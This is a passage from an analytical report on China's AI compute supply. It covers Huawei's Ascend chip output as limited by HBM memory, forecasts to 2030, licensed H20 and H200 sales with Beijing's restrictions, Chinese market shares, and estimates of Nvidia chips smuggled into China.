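Epoch AI bases its 2026 estimate on the memory Huawei can get, because each kind of memory works with only certain chips. The Korean stockpile is mostly an older generation, HBM2E, which suits the 910C. The 950DT needs faster and larger stacks. The cheaper 950PR probably doesn't use HBM. Its memory seems close to LPDDR, the slower kind used in phones. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, produces LPDDR in quantity.

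The chip counts come from Epoch AI. The last column converts them to H100e, at 0.51 per 950 and 0.79 per 910C.

| Chip | Memory | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Chinese, not HBM | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Korean stockpile, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| All | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

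Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 23 million H100s. Huawei's output would be 3.8% of that computing power, or 6% at the edge of the confidence intervals. Nvidia would make about four times as many chips as Huawei, and its average chip would be 6.6 times as powerful.

More than 40% of Huawei's computing power for the year depends on Korean memory, and only about 14% on Chinese HBM. The figures for smuggled memory are the least reliable. Epoch AI infers them from unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory, assuming a price of $15 per gigabyte, and calls the result highly speculative. If the distributors charged much more in 2026, the same revenue would correspond to less memory.

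News from late 2026 suggests that the estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM is too high. Downing's *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (2026) reports that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume by late November, though Huawei ships HBM under its own name without revealing who makes it. CFi.CN's *华为自研HBM突破位宽翻倍 960DT成国产大模型训练新底座* (2026) cites an unnamed research note that expects volume supply of the 950DT only at the end of 2026 or in early 2027, and attributes this to a lack of production capacity rather than demand. If no 950DTs reach customers in 2026, the estimate of Huawei's output falls to about 720,000 H100e, or 3.1% of Nvidia's. The same note gives a full-year target of about 750,000 for the 950PR, which supports the larger part of the estimate.

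### CXMT's progress with HBM

CXMT already makes ordinary memory on a large scale. Its capacity grew from 100,000 wafers a month at the start of 2024 to 290,000 by the end of 2025, according to CRN Asia's *China's memory makers are playing a long game and it's working*. SemiAnalysis estimates that only 5,000 of those 290,000 wafers went into HBM.

HBM is harder to make because the factory has to thin the memory dies, run vertical connections through them and bond them to a base die that routes the signals in and out. ChinaTalk's *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* argues that the memory dies, the base die and the packaging will each limit CXMT at different generations of HBM.

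In January 2026, TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* reported that technical barriers and requirements to use Chinese suppliers were delaying CXMT's mass production. CXMT has since begun making HBM3E in small quantities, according to The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*.

Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) cites two people familiar with the plans. CXMT expected to begin limited production by the end of the year, although only 20% to 30% of its HBM3E chips were usable, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix, and in tests its HBM3E performed more like the previous generation, HBM3. At a yield of 25%, CXMT needs almost three times as many wafers as SK Hynix to make the same amount of memory. It is going ahead because Chinese chip designers can't get enough HBM elsewhere.

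### Forecasts to 2030

Epoch AI has also modelled what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. It uses SemiAnalysis's forecast that CXMT will devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Epoch assumes that Huawei gets 75% of this memory at first and 65% in 2028, as Cambricon, Alibaba and others buy more. It also assumes that a smaller company, XMC, makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT, all of it for Huawei, and that five months pass between starting a wafer and finishing a chip.

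| Year | Huawei, Chinese HBM only | Nvidia | Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.12 million H100e | 23 million | 0.5% |
| 2028 | just under 1 million | nearly 100 million | 1% |

The forecast of about 1% leaves out chips without HBM, such as the 950PR. Including them raises Huawei's 2026 output with Chinese memory to 500,000 H100e, or 2.2% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI sees no sign that Huawei plans to release another chip like the 950PR before 2030, but Huawei could change its plans if the shortage lasts.

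Epoch AI offers only a rough scenario for 2030. It optimistically assumes that China's memory makers will together process 2 million wafers a month, almost seven times CXMT's capacity at the end of 2025, and use 30% of them for HBM. Huawei could then produce 12 to 18 million H100e, still less than a fifth of what Nvidia should produce in 2028.

Smuggling wouldn't close the gap either. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as Chinese companies supplied to it in 2028, its output would reach about 11 million H100e, or 11% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI considers this implausible because the memory would cost more than $40 billion at $15 per gigabyte. At the Shenzhen broker's price, assuming 24 gigabytes per unit, it would cost over $400 billion.

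Epoch AI expects the main cause of the gap to change by 2028. It divides Nvidia's lead over Huawei, again counting only Chinese HBM, into two factors:

$$\text{lead in computing power} = \text{lead in usable HBM} \times \text{lead in computing power per gigabyte}$$

In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so its lead in total computing power is almost 200-fold. By 2028 its HBM lead shrinks to 11-fold as CXMT expands, but its lead per gigabyte grows to about 9-fold, which leaves a total lead of roughly 100-fold. If Huawei had as much HBM as Nvidia, Nvidia would still lead 2.7-fold in 2026 and about 9-fold in 2028, so more memory helps Huawei less as its chips fall further behind.

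Much of this shift depends on one Nvidia chip, the Rubin Ultra. Epoch AI assumes it will have 256 gigabytes of memory, but early reports gave a figure of one terabyte. With a terabyte, the lead per gigabyte would be only a little over twofold, and HBM would remain the larger part of the problem. More recent reports point to smaller sizes, possibly as low as 192 gigabytes, because Nvidia is short of memory too.

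The Council on Foreign Relations made a simpler forecast in December 2025. It assumed numbers of chips instead of deriving them from memory supply:

| Year | Huawei's chips, median case | Huawei's chips, aggressive case | Output relative to Nvidia's, aggressive case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 400,000 | 800,000 | 5% |
| 2026 | 1 million | 2 million | 4% |
| 2027 | 2 million | 4 million | 2% |

In the Council's median case, Huawei's output falls to 1% of Nvidia's by 2027. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million chips for 2026 is halfway between the Council's median and aggressive cases. For 2025, Epoch AI's central estimate now matches the Council's aggressive one of 800,000 chips. The Council called that number double the highest public estimates, but SemiAnalysis had published 805,000 three months earlier. The Council says SemiAnalysis estimated 200,000 to 300,000 chips for 2025, which is close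 to SemiAnalysis's forecast for 2026.

The Council also assumed that Huawei would make only 950s in 2027. Huawei has since brought forward the Ascend 960DT, which is twice as fast, so the percentages for 2027 could be up to twice as high. Even then, Huawei's output in the aggressive case would not gain on Nvidia's.

### The case for faster growth

Huawei is on course to make nearly twice as many chips in 2026 as in 2025, although SemiAnalysis expected it to make fewer. SemiAnalysis estimated that Chinese HBM would be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, and it considered slower memory unsuitable for the leading language models. Huawei designed the 950PR around slower memory anyway, for the part of language-model work that least needs fast memory.

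SemiAnalysis also calculated that Huawei could make over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough HBM for all the dies that Chinese factories could produce. That would be about 4 million H100e, or 17% of Nvidia's output. Huawei would need more memory to do this, but not better lithography machines, and Chinese memory production is growing quickly. If CXMT raised its yield from 25% to 70%, it would get almost three times as much HBM from the same wafers. CXMT stockpiled years' worth of equipment in 2024, and SemiAnalysis reports that it can still buy leading Japanese tools for making the vertical connections in HBM. Yu (2026) describes a near-frenzied expansion of Chinese chip factories in *China's advanced-chip gap could close well before its lithography gap does*.

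Epoch AI's model already accounts for much of this growth, including better yields. CXMT would overturn the model's forecast only by expanding much faster than SemiAnalysis itself expects.

Huawei is also releasing new designs more quickly. In September it moved up the Ascend 960DT by three quarters, to early 2027, and promised a new generation every year through 2029, according to Ma's *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (2026). In February it will present its own HBM design, with twice as many data connections as the current HBM4 standard, according to Faisal's *Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins* (2026). Even if the conference paper shows that the design works, Huawei would still need a factory to make it in volume.

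Releasing the 960DT earlier may not help much while memory is scarce. CFi.CN lists it with 288 gigabytes of memory, three times as much as the 96-gigabyte version of the 950DT that Epoch AI expects for 2026, but with only twice the computing power. The same supply of HBM would therefore provide a third less computing power if used in 960DTs instead of those 950DTs. According to the investigation that Stan summarises, Huawei has told some customers that the 960DT will run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and has asked some customers to find the memory themselves. SK Hynix says it has not supplied Huawei since 2020.

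### LogicFolding

Huawei's longer-term plan for getting around the lithography limit is LogicFolding, which splits a circuit across two or more stacked dies bonded with dense copper connections. Each layer still has SMIC's larger transistors, but the chip has more of them in the same footprint, and some signals travel shorter distances. Huawei aims to match the density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031.

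Huawei is folding phone chips first. It reports that its first folded chip, from 2026, has 54% more transistors per square millimetre of footprint. The chip can either use 41% less power for the same performance or run at a 13% higher clock speed. China has long experience in packaging, and US export controls don't cover most of the bonding tools.

A large AI chip is much harder to fold than a phone chip. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's example, half of all two-layer stacks of phone-sized dies would work, but only about 1% of stacks of 800-square-millimetre dies would. Testing the dies before bonding them would avoid much of this loss, but Huawei would still have to remove hundreds of watts of heat from the stack. Huawei doesn't plan to fold an Ascend until 2030. Nvidia's Feynman should have stacked logic in 2028, with much denser layers from TSMC.

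Folding also doesn't produce more transistors per wafer, since every extra layer is another piece of silicon from SMIC. But Huawei could use it to put more computing power next to each gigabyte of memory. That would address the weakness that Epoch AI expects to matter most from 2028 on, but it would use up SMIC's spare capacity faster.

### What would prove each side wrong

Epoch AI's forecast would be clearly wrong if Huawei sold 3 million 960DTs in 2028 and teardowns found Chinese HBM in them. Those chips would amount to about 3 million H100 equivalents, three times the model's limit. An earlier sign would be a drop in the Shenzhen price of HBM3E back to a few hundred dollars without more supply from Korea.

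SemiAnalysis's claim that SMIC has capacity to spare would be wrong if Huawei got much more memory, from any source, and its output barely rose. The case for rapid growth in Chinese memory production would look weak if CXMT's yield was still around 25% at the end of 2027, or if most buyers of the 960DT had to supply their own Korean HBM. LogicFolding will take longer to judge, because a successful phone chip would be little evidence that Huawei can use the technique in an Ascend chip.

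## Licensed sales to China and Beijing's response

For most of the first three years of the controls, Chinese companies could buy American accelerators legally, because Nvidia and AMD kept designing chips below the thresholds. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts all legal purchases from foreign suppliers at just over 460,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 395,000 to 570,000. The H20 accounts for about half of that total, and the A100 for most of the uncertainty. Epoch AI's data on chip owners imply only about 340,000 H100e, probably because they start in 2022 and miss the A100s that China bought earlier.

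### What the H20 sales added

ChinaTalk estimates that China bought 1,495,352 H20s before the United States stopped the sales in April 2025. Together they have the computing power of 223,658 H100s. Epoch AI found that most reported prices were around $12,000 or a little more, so Chinese customers paid roughly $18 billion. Outside China, Nvidia's Hopper chips sold for about $25,000 on average. At that price, the same money would have bought:

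$$\frac{\$18\ \text{billion}}{\$25{,}000\ \text{per H100}} = 720{,}000\ \text{H100s}$$

That is 3.2 times the computing power China actually got. An H20 provided 15% of an H100's computing power for about half the price. The result doesn't depend much on the H100's price. At $28,200, Epoch AI's central estimate for 2024, the factor is 2.9. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the H200 provides only twice as much computing power per dollar as the H20, but their figures imply that an H200 costs 3.3 times as much as an H20.

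AMD's equivalent chip, the MI308X, hardly changes the picture. ChinaTalk cites an estimate of 32,500 sold, or 21,523 H100e.

The H20's memory, however, is about a fifth faster than the H100's. China's H20s have as much memory bandwidth as 1.8 million H100s, two and a half times what $18 billion would have bought in H100s. According to ChinaTalk, the H20 is arguably more powerful than the H100 for running finished models. Companies that wanted to train large models lost two thirds of the computing power their money could have bought, but those running chatbots may have got a better deal than their American competitors.

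Demand for the H20 jumped in early 2025, when Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent rushed to buy chips to run DeepSeek's new models, according to Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026). In *The H20 Problem*, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, counted more than 1.3 million H20s awaiting export, worth over $16 billion. The licence requirement followed, and Nvidia wrote off $5.5 billion for the lost sales.

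### Why Beijing refused the H20

When the US government offered licences for the H20 that summer, Chinese authorities cited security concerns and told AI companies not to buy it. Nvidia stopped making the chip. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%* links the instruction to an interview in which Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, talked about getting Chinese developers addicted to American technology.

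The Council on Foreign Relations concluded in December 2025 that Beijing's refusal of the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic". China makes so few AI chips that any American ones would help, so Beijing was probably holding out for something better. But the United States then approved the H200, which has more than six times the H20's computing power, and Beijing restricted that too. It may now be holding out for Blackwell chips, but this would be a damaging way to bargain, since Chinese companies have gone without H200s for most of a year.

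Brookings explains the policy mainly as industrial strategy. In the early 2000s, China refused to let Visa and Mastercard handle domestic payments, even though their networks were better than that of the new Chinese company UnionPay. Shops put up with worse service for years while UnionPay caught up. Mastercard did not process its first domestic payment in China until 2024. The analogy to Huawei is imperfect because Huawei has to build its chips without the world's best equipment, a constraint UnionPay did not face in building its network.

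Distrust of the United States is another reason. Chinese companies had built data centres around the H20 when Washington cut off the supply, and Brookings thinks Chinese officials expected the same to happen with the H200. The companies would still rather buy from Nvidia, partly because Huawei competes with Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent in cloud computing.

By July 2026 Beijing had softened its position. *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, cites a report by The Information that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training models. Approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips. For running models, officials wanted companies to use Chinese processors first.

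This helps explain why Beijing would turn away the H20 but let in some of the more powerful H200s. The H20 is good at running models, which Huawei's Ascend chips can also do, so it competes directly with Huawei. Chinese chips have had the most trouble with training, and a limited number of H200s can help there without taking many customers from Huawei.

### Where the H200s went

The United States had approved ten Chinese buyers by May 2026, but Brookings reports that Nvidia had sold them no H200s by the middle of the month. In July, Jeffrey Kessler of BIS told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026).

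ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August. James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) puts the American allowance at up to 100,000 chips per company, most of which must stay outside the mainland. At the end of August, Nvidia still forecast no data-centre revenue from China, according to Stan's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (2026).

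The forecast was too low. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to another Reuters story, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026). But on 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them and had left them out of its next forecast, without explaining why.

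Two days later, the House Foreign Affairs Committee released American licensing records. Companies had asked to send 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China, and BIS had approved 879,868, including 150,000 for Tencent and its subsidiaries and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The entries are labelled "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The records cover licences granted from December 2025 to May 2026, so they don't show what was delivered in the autumn.

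The table puts the published numbers side by side. The estimate based on Nvidia's revenue assumes a price of $25,000 per chip.

| Stage | Chips |
|---|---|
| Companies asked to export | 3.4 million |
| BIS approved by May 2026 | 879,868 |
| Waiting in Hong Kong in early November | about 600,000 |
| Beijing might approve in total | fewer than 200,000 |
| Nvidia sold in the quarter to 25 October | about 96,000 |
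| Each of several large internet companies received | about 10,000 |

The Hong Kong figure comes from two people who spoke to Reuters, and the figure for deliveries to internet companies comes from one person. The deliveries fit Nvidia's accounts well. Even at $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 chips, enough for several deliveries of 10,000.

The stockpile is harder to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, because 600,000 H200s at $25,000 each would be worth $15 billion, more than six times what the company reported. The chips can't have been sold earlier either, since Kessler said in July that very few had reached even Hong Kong. Nvidia may not have booked the sale of chips that customers can't yet import, or server makers may have bought them elsewhere and moved them to Hong Kong. The sources may also have overstated the number. American customs revenue could help settle the question,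 because the 25% tariff on $15 billion of chips would raise about $3.75 billion.

The chips probably can't be used much where they are, because Hong Kong can't power them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. An H200 draws up to 700 watts. With Epoch AI's data-centre allowance for other server equipment, 600,000 of them would need about 730 megawatts, more than four times the electricity supply for computing at Huawei's flagship site in Horinger.

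### What the stockpile would add

An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so releasing the whole stockpile would add about 600,000 H100e. That is more computing power than all the foreign chips China had legally bought before 2026, and 2.7 times that of all the H20s. But the stockpile has only about half the H20s' total memory bandwidth.

China had about 2 million H100e at the end of 2025, judging by Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), so the stockpile would have increased that total by 30%. Huawei should add 720,000 to 880,000 H100e during 2026, so by the end of the year the stockpile would increase the total by roughly a fifth. China's share of the world's computing power would rise by only about one percentage point, because the world's stock is growing so quickly.

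Before any H200s arrived, several American think tanks estimated the effects of much larger sales. In *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* (Council on Foreign Relations, January 2026), McGuire calculated that a million H200s would increase the computing power installed in China that year by 250% over domestic chips alone. McGuire expected the volume limit to allow about a million because Nvidia had sold around 2 million H200s in the United States.

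Three other groups made similar comparisons: the Institute for Progress in a March report (IFP 2026), the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) in *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026). The last column of the table is calculated from their figures.

| Estimate | H200s | Compared with China's own output in 2026 | Implied Chinese output |
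|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire | 1 million | 2.5 times | 400,000 H100e |
| IFP | up to 1 million | about 4 times | 250,000 H100e |
| IAPS | 890,000 | over 2.5 times | under 360,000 H100e |
| CNAS | 2.3 million | about twice | 1.15 million H100e |

The estimates differ more on how much China can make than on how many chips the rule allows. Epoch AI's later estimate for Huawei alone is 880,000 H100e, more than twice McGuire's implied figure for the whole country. With Epoch AI's figure, a million H200s would still more than double domestic supply, adding about 114% instead of 250%.

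The Council on Foreign Relations also estimated that if China bought 3 million H200s in 2026, it would acquire more computing power that year than it could make in any year before 2028 or 2029. If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance shared the chips equally and each put them in one place, each would have a data centre almost three times as powerful as the largest operating at the time. The American data centre Colossus 2 now has about 1.2 million H100e, well above the 750,000 H200s each Chinese company would have received.

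Actual sales were much smaller than in any of these scenarios. Nvidia sold roughly 96,000 chips in the autumn, about a tenth of the million in McGuire's scenario and about 5% of what China already had. McGuire had predicted that the rule would block most exports if BIS enforced it faithfully. BIS approved nearly 900,000 chips, but Beijing held most of them back.

### Market shares in China

Nvidia's share of the Chinese market is 55% according to one widely quoted figure and zero according to another. The 55% comes from the market research firm IDC and refers to the number of cards shipped in 2025. Tom's Hardware gives these figures from a Reuters report on IDC's data:

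| Supplier | Cards shipped in 2025 | Share of about 4 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2.2 million | 55% |
| Huawei | 812,000 | 20% |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 256,000 | 6% |
| AMD | 160,000 | 4% |
| Cambricon | 116,000 | 3% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 116,000 | 3% |
| Other Chinese suppliers | about 350,000 | 9% |

IDC's numbers for Huawei and Cambricon are within 2% of Epoch AI's estimate and Cambricon's annual report, but its numbers for American companies are much higher than other estimates. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, and analysts estimate that it bought about a million of those in 2024, which leaves roughly half a million for 2025. IDC's figure of 160,000 for AMD is five times ChinaTalk's estimate for the MI308X.

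IDC probably includes many weaker cards that Epoch AI leaves out, such as those for workstations. It may also include some chips that reached China unofficially. Either way, counting cards exaggerates Nvidia's share of computing power. Half a million H20s add up to about 75,000 H100e, while Huawei's 2025 chips add up to 530,000. If these were the only chips on the market, Nvidia's share of the year's computing power would be 12%.

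Cambricon's share is also smaller by computing power. Its main chip is equivalent to about a quarter of an H100, so 116,000 cards would come to roughly 30,000 H100e, or 6% of Huawei's total. Cambricon and Kunlunxin tied in the number of cards sold, and T-Head sold more than twice as many as either, but no comparable estimate of computing power is available for Kunlunxin or T-Head.

The claims of zero refer to a later period and a narrower market. Jensen Huang said the restrictions had reduced Nvidia's share of AI data-centre chips in China from a near monopoly to effectively nothing, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). Brookings wrote in June 2026 that American companies had "exactly zero market share". This was fair for new official sales that spring, but it was soon out of date. If Huawei spreads its 2026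 output evenly over the year, it makes about 220,000 H100e a quarter, so Nvidia's autumn sales of 96,000 would be around 30% of the two companies' combined supply. Now that Nvidia has stopped shipping H200s, its share is probably close to zero again.

These percentages don't measure which chips Chinese developers use most, because companies still run the Nvidia chips they bought in earlier years. Epoch AI found that domestic chips had never been predominant among the leading Chinese AI developers.

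### Whether a protected market helps Huawei

Critics argue that the controls speed up Chinese self-reliance by sending Nvidia's customers to Huawei. Beijing's purchasing policy strengthens this effect by keeping out most of the chips Washington is willing to license. Together, the two governments have given Huawei and Cambricon a protected market.

*US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), from the state newspaper Global Times, makes this case from the Chinese side. The newspaper has reason to present the controls as a failure, but its experts are fairly specific about where Chinese chips can replace Nvidia's. Chen Jing, of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute, thinks chips from Huawei and Cambricon can already handle many of the tasks involved in running models. In June, China Mobile and Huawei tested an Ascend system on a live telecoms network with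 long inputs, a kind of work that suits the H200's fast memory. Chen expects training the next generation of large models to be much harder.

The usual reply is that Huawei already sells nearly everything it can make. If memory and manufacturing limit its output, more orders lengthen the queue without increasing production. Evidence from 2026 supports this. Buyers such as DeepSeek face waits of more than a year for the latest chips, and SMIC is running at 98% of capacity, according to an analyst quoted in *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026). Huawei has also raised its prices sharply.

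Nvidia's order book also points to a shortage. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million RTX PRO 5500s, a workstation card that export rules still allow, for about $11,400 each. Nvidia told partners that they might get only 5% to 10% of what they asked for, BNN Bloomberg reports. Total Chinese orders exceed 6 million cards, while Nvidia expects to make at most 3 million for the whole world in 2027. (Some customers may be ordering more than they need in the hope of getting a larger allocation.)

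Prices on the unofficial market suggest a real shortage. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times as much as a year earlier. That is at least 750,000 yuan per H100e, including the rest of the server. Huawei's 950DT costs about 490,000 yuan per H100e at its new price. Buyers were paying roughly 50% more for the same computing power from Nvidia, and Huawei still had a long waiting list.

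China is so short of AI chips that letting in the 600,000 H200s would probably take few immediate sales from Huawei. Keeping them out doesn't lead Huawei to produce an extra 600,000 H100e of Ascends, because it would have to increase its 2026 output by more than two thirds. In the short run, Beijing's restrictions mostly reduce the computing power available to Chinese companies.

The longer-run argument is that guaranteed demand and high prices can pay for new factories, better memory and the next chip design. Huawei expects about $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year and is already equipping its own factories. A shortage can also make otherwise unattractive production worthwhile, as with CXMT's advanced memory.

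It is uncertain how much of this investment the controls caused, since Beijing wanted its own chip industry anyway and can subsidise factories whether or not they make money. Extra revenue can pay for more engineers and more of the older chipmaking equipment, but a new factory takes years to affect the supply of Ascend chips.

Software can change sooner, as DeepSeek's work on Ascends has shown. Chen thinks Nvidia will lose much of its CUDA advantage once customers can run their models reliably on other chips. Allowing H200s for training while steering companies towards Chinese chips for running models could therefore help Huawei even if its factories are at full capacity. Chen estimates that the H20s and H200s already in China can support companies' current operations for another six to twelve months.

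## Estimates of chips smuggled into China

Chinese companies also buy Nvidia chips that are not licensed for export to China. No company reports these sales, so researchers estimate them from evidence outside and inside the country. Outside China, prosecutors and journalists uncover cases of diversion, in which chips go somewhere other than their authorized destination. Inside China, selling the chips is legal, so dealers advertise them and researchers can count the dealers.

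Epoch AI's April 2026 model produces two estimates of the smuggled chips that physically entered China by the end of 2025, one from evidence of chips leaving legitimate trade and the other from evidence of chips reaching buyers. The two estimates should roughly agree, because every smuggled chip has to do both.

### Starting from reported cases

Epoch AI collected twelve cases from indictments and news investigations, leaving out attempts known to have failed. Supermicro is an American server maker, and Megaspeed and Aperia are cloud companies in Singapore.

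| Case | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro employees | 80,000 | 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 |
| Aperia | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Nine smaller cases | about 18,000 | about 18,000 |
| Epoch AI's total | 157,000 | 282,000 |

The total could be too high, because some allegations may be false and some of the chips may never have reached China. Epoch AI therefore counts only $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion of the $2.5 billion in servers in the Supermicro case, and anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's 50,000 chips. It also applies a general discount for inaccurate reporting, with a median accuracy of 80%. The total could just as easily be too low, since most smuggling probably never comes to light. The last step is to divide by the detection rate, the share of smuggling that investigators or reporters have found:

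$$\text{smuggled} = \frac{\text{reported H100e that reached China} \times \text{accuracy of reports}}{\text{detection rate}}$$

Taking the midpoint of the range for each of the two big cases leaves about 190,000 H100e, and multiplying by the 80% accuracy gives 152,000. The table shows this number divided by different detection rates.

| Detection rate | H100e smuggled through 2025 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million |
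| 25% (Epoch AI's median) | 610,000 |
| 33% | 460,000 |
| 60% | 250,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

Epoch AI's full Monte Carlo model gives a median estimate of 530,000 H100e smuggled into China, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Changing only the detection rate in the simple calculation produces almost the same range, so most of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate, which nobody has measured. Epoch AI gives the range for this rate as 10% to 80% in the main text and 10% to 60% in a note.

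The median of 25% is based partly on research into other hidden offences. Studies suggest that about 25% of tax evasion and about 33% of corporate fraud is detected. Epoch AI expects a higher rate than for some other kinds of smuggling because catching a repeat offender can also expose earlier shipments. However, a single American export control officer covers all of South-East Asia and Australasia, according to the Center for a New American Security working paper *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025).

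Using a single detection rate for all cases may also be misleading, because large schemes are presumably easier to find than a dealer with 50 chips. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases make up almost 90% of the reported computing power. Dividing by 25% means assuming that for every big scheme in the list, three times as much computing power got through unnoticed. If investigators have already found most of the big schemes, the true total is closer to the bottom of the range.

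### Starting from sellers in China

The estimate from the Chinese side multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors of restricted chips online and spoke to 25 of them. Grunewald and Fist assumed that the true number was between 38 and 150, and that the average seller sold between 17 and 1,000 chips a month. Epoch AI uses the same ranges for 2024. It also assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such dealers and that the end users arrange the rest themselves. With values from the middle of each range, the result for 2024 is:

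$$\frac{75\ \text{sellers} \times 1{,}600\ \text{chips a year}}{0.82} \approx 146{,}000\ \text{chips}$$

The sales figure is the weaker of the two inputs. In the news reports that Grunewald and Fist collected, the average seller sold about 200 chips a year, the bottom of their range. Using 200 instead of 1,600 reduces the result to 18,000 chips. They set the range higher because reporters had also found single orders of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, and because the largest and most professional smugglers may avoid reporters. They concede that large orders are also more likely to make the news.

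For 2025, Epoch AI widens its range for the number of sellers to between 20 and 200, because fewer reports counted them that year. It also allows for much larger sellers between April and July, when the United States had stopped sales of the H20. The Financial Times reported that smugglers sold more than $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips in China in those months, and that one seller accounted for almost $400 million. Epoch AI converts the $1 billion to about 44,000 H100e.

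### The combined estimate

Epoch AI blends the two estimates by averaging random draws from them, giving more weight to the reported cases because these include specific quantities.

| Estimate | Median H100e | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| From reported cases | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
| From sellers in China | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

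The combined median is higher than 615,000, the midpoint of the two estimates' medians, even though the lower estimate has more weight. This is because both distributions have a long tail of very high values, and a single high draw pulls up the average of a pair. Averaging also narrows the interval, because a very high draw from one estimate is usually averaged with an ordinary draw from the other. This narrowing is justified only if the errors in the two estimates are unrelated. Both use some of the same news investigations, and some of the chips that the Financial Times found on sale may have come from the Supermicro scheme, so the interval is probably too narrow.

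Most of the estimated 660,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) smuggled into China, about a third of the country's computing power, arrived in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that 159,000 H100e were smuggled in 2024 and 480,000 in 2025. The number of chips rose by two thirds, from 169,000 to 280,000, but their combined computing power roughly tripled because about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, each equivalent to about two and a half H100s.

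### How independent the rival estimates are

Two other groups have published estimates with similar results. The table gives medians, which don't add up exactly across years.

| Estimate, in H100e | 2024 | 2025 | Through 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 103,000 | none | none |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 | 312,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 660,000 |

The first two figures for 2024 both come from an estimate by Grunewald and Fist that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China, with a 90% interval from under 20,000 to almost 800,000. ChinaTalk counts each chip as one H100. Epoch AI converts the estimate to 103,000 H100e, because Grunewald and Fist assumed that about a third of the chips were older A100s.

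ChinaTalk ran its own simulation for 2025, similar to Grunewald and Fist's. It raised its median by 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e, in response to news of the Supermicro case. Its estimate still differs from Epoch AI's in both the number of chips and their type, since Epoch AI assumes that more of them were Blackwells.

The three estimates share sources, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. ChinaTalk's total builds on Grunewald and Fist's, half of Epoch AI's method reuses their ranges for sellers, and all three depend on a small number of news investigations. Epoch AI also thanks Grunewald, Fist and ChinaTalk's analyst for comments on its report. If reporters consistently saw only the smallest dealers, or believed dealers who exaggerated their stock, all three estimates would be wrong in the same direction.

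As a further check, Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 57 listings for restricted servers and 75 for single cards. Sellers who stated their stock claimed an average of about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per card listing. Applying these averages to all 132 listings gives roughly 100,000 chips in December 2024. But some listings were probably fake, and nobody checked the claimed stock, so they treat the search mainly as evidence that a market exists.

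### The gap in Malaysia's trade figures

Customs data provide a check that doesn't depend on dealers or journalists. For 2024 and 2025, China reported server imports from Malaysia worth about six times what Malaysia reported exporting to China. Juniewicz finds the $3.2 billion gap consistent with smuggling.

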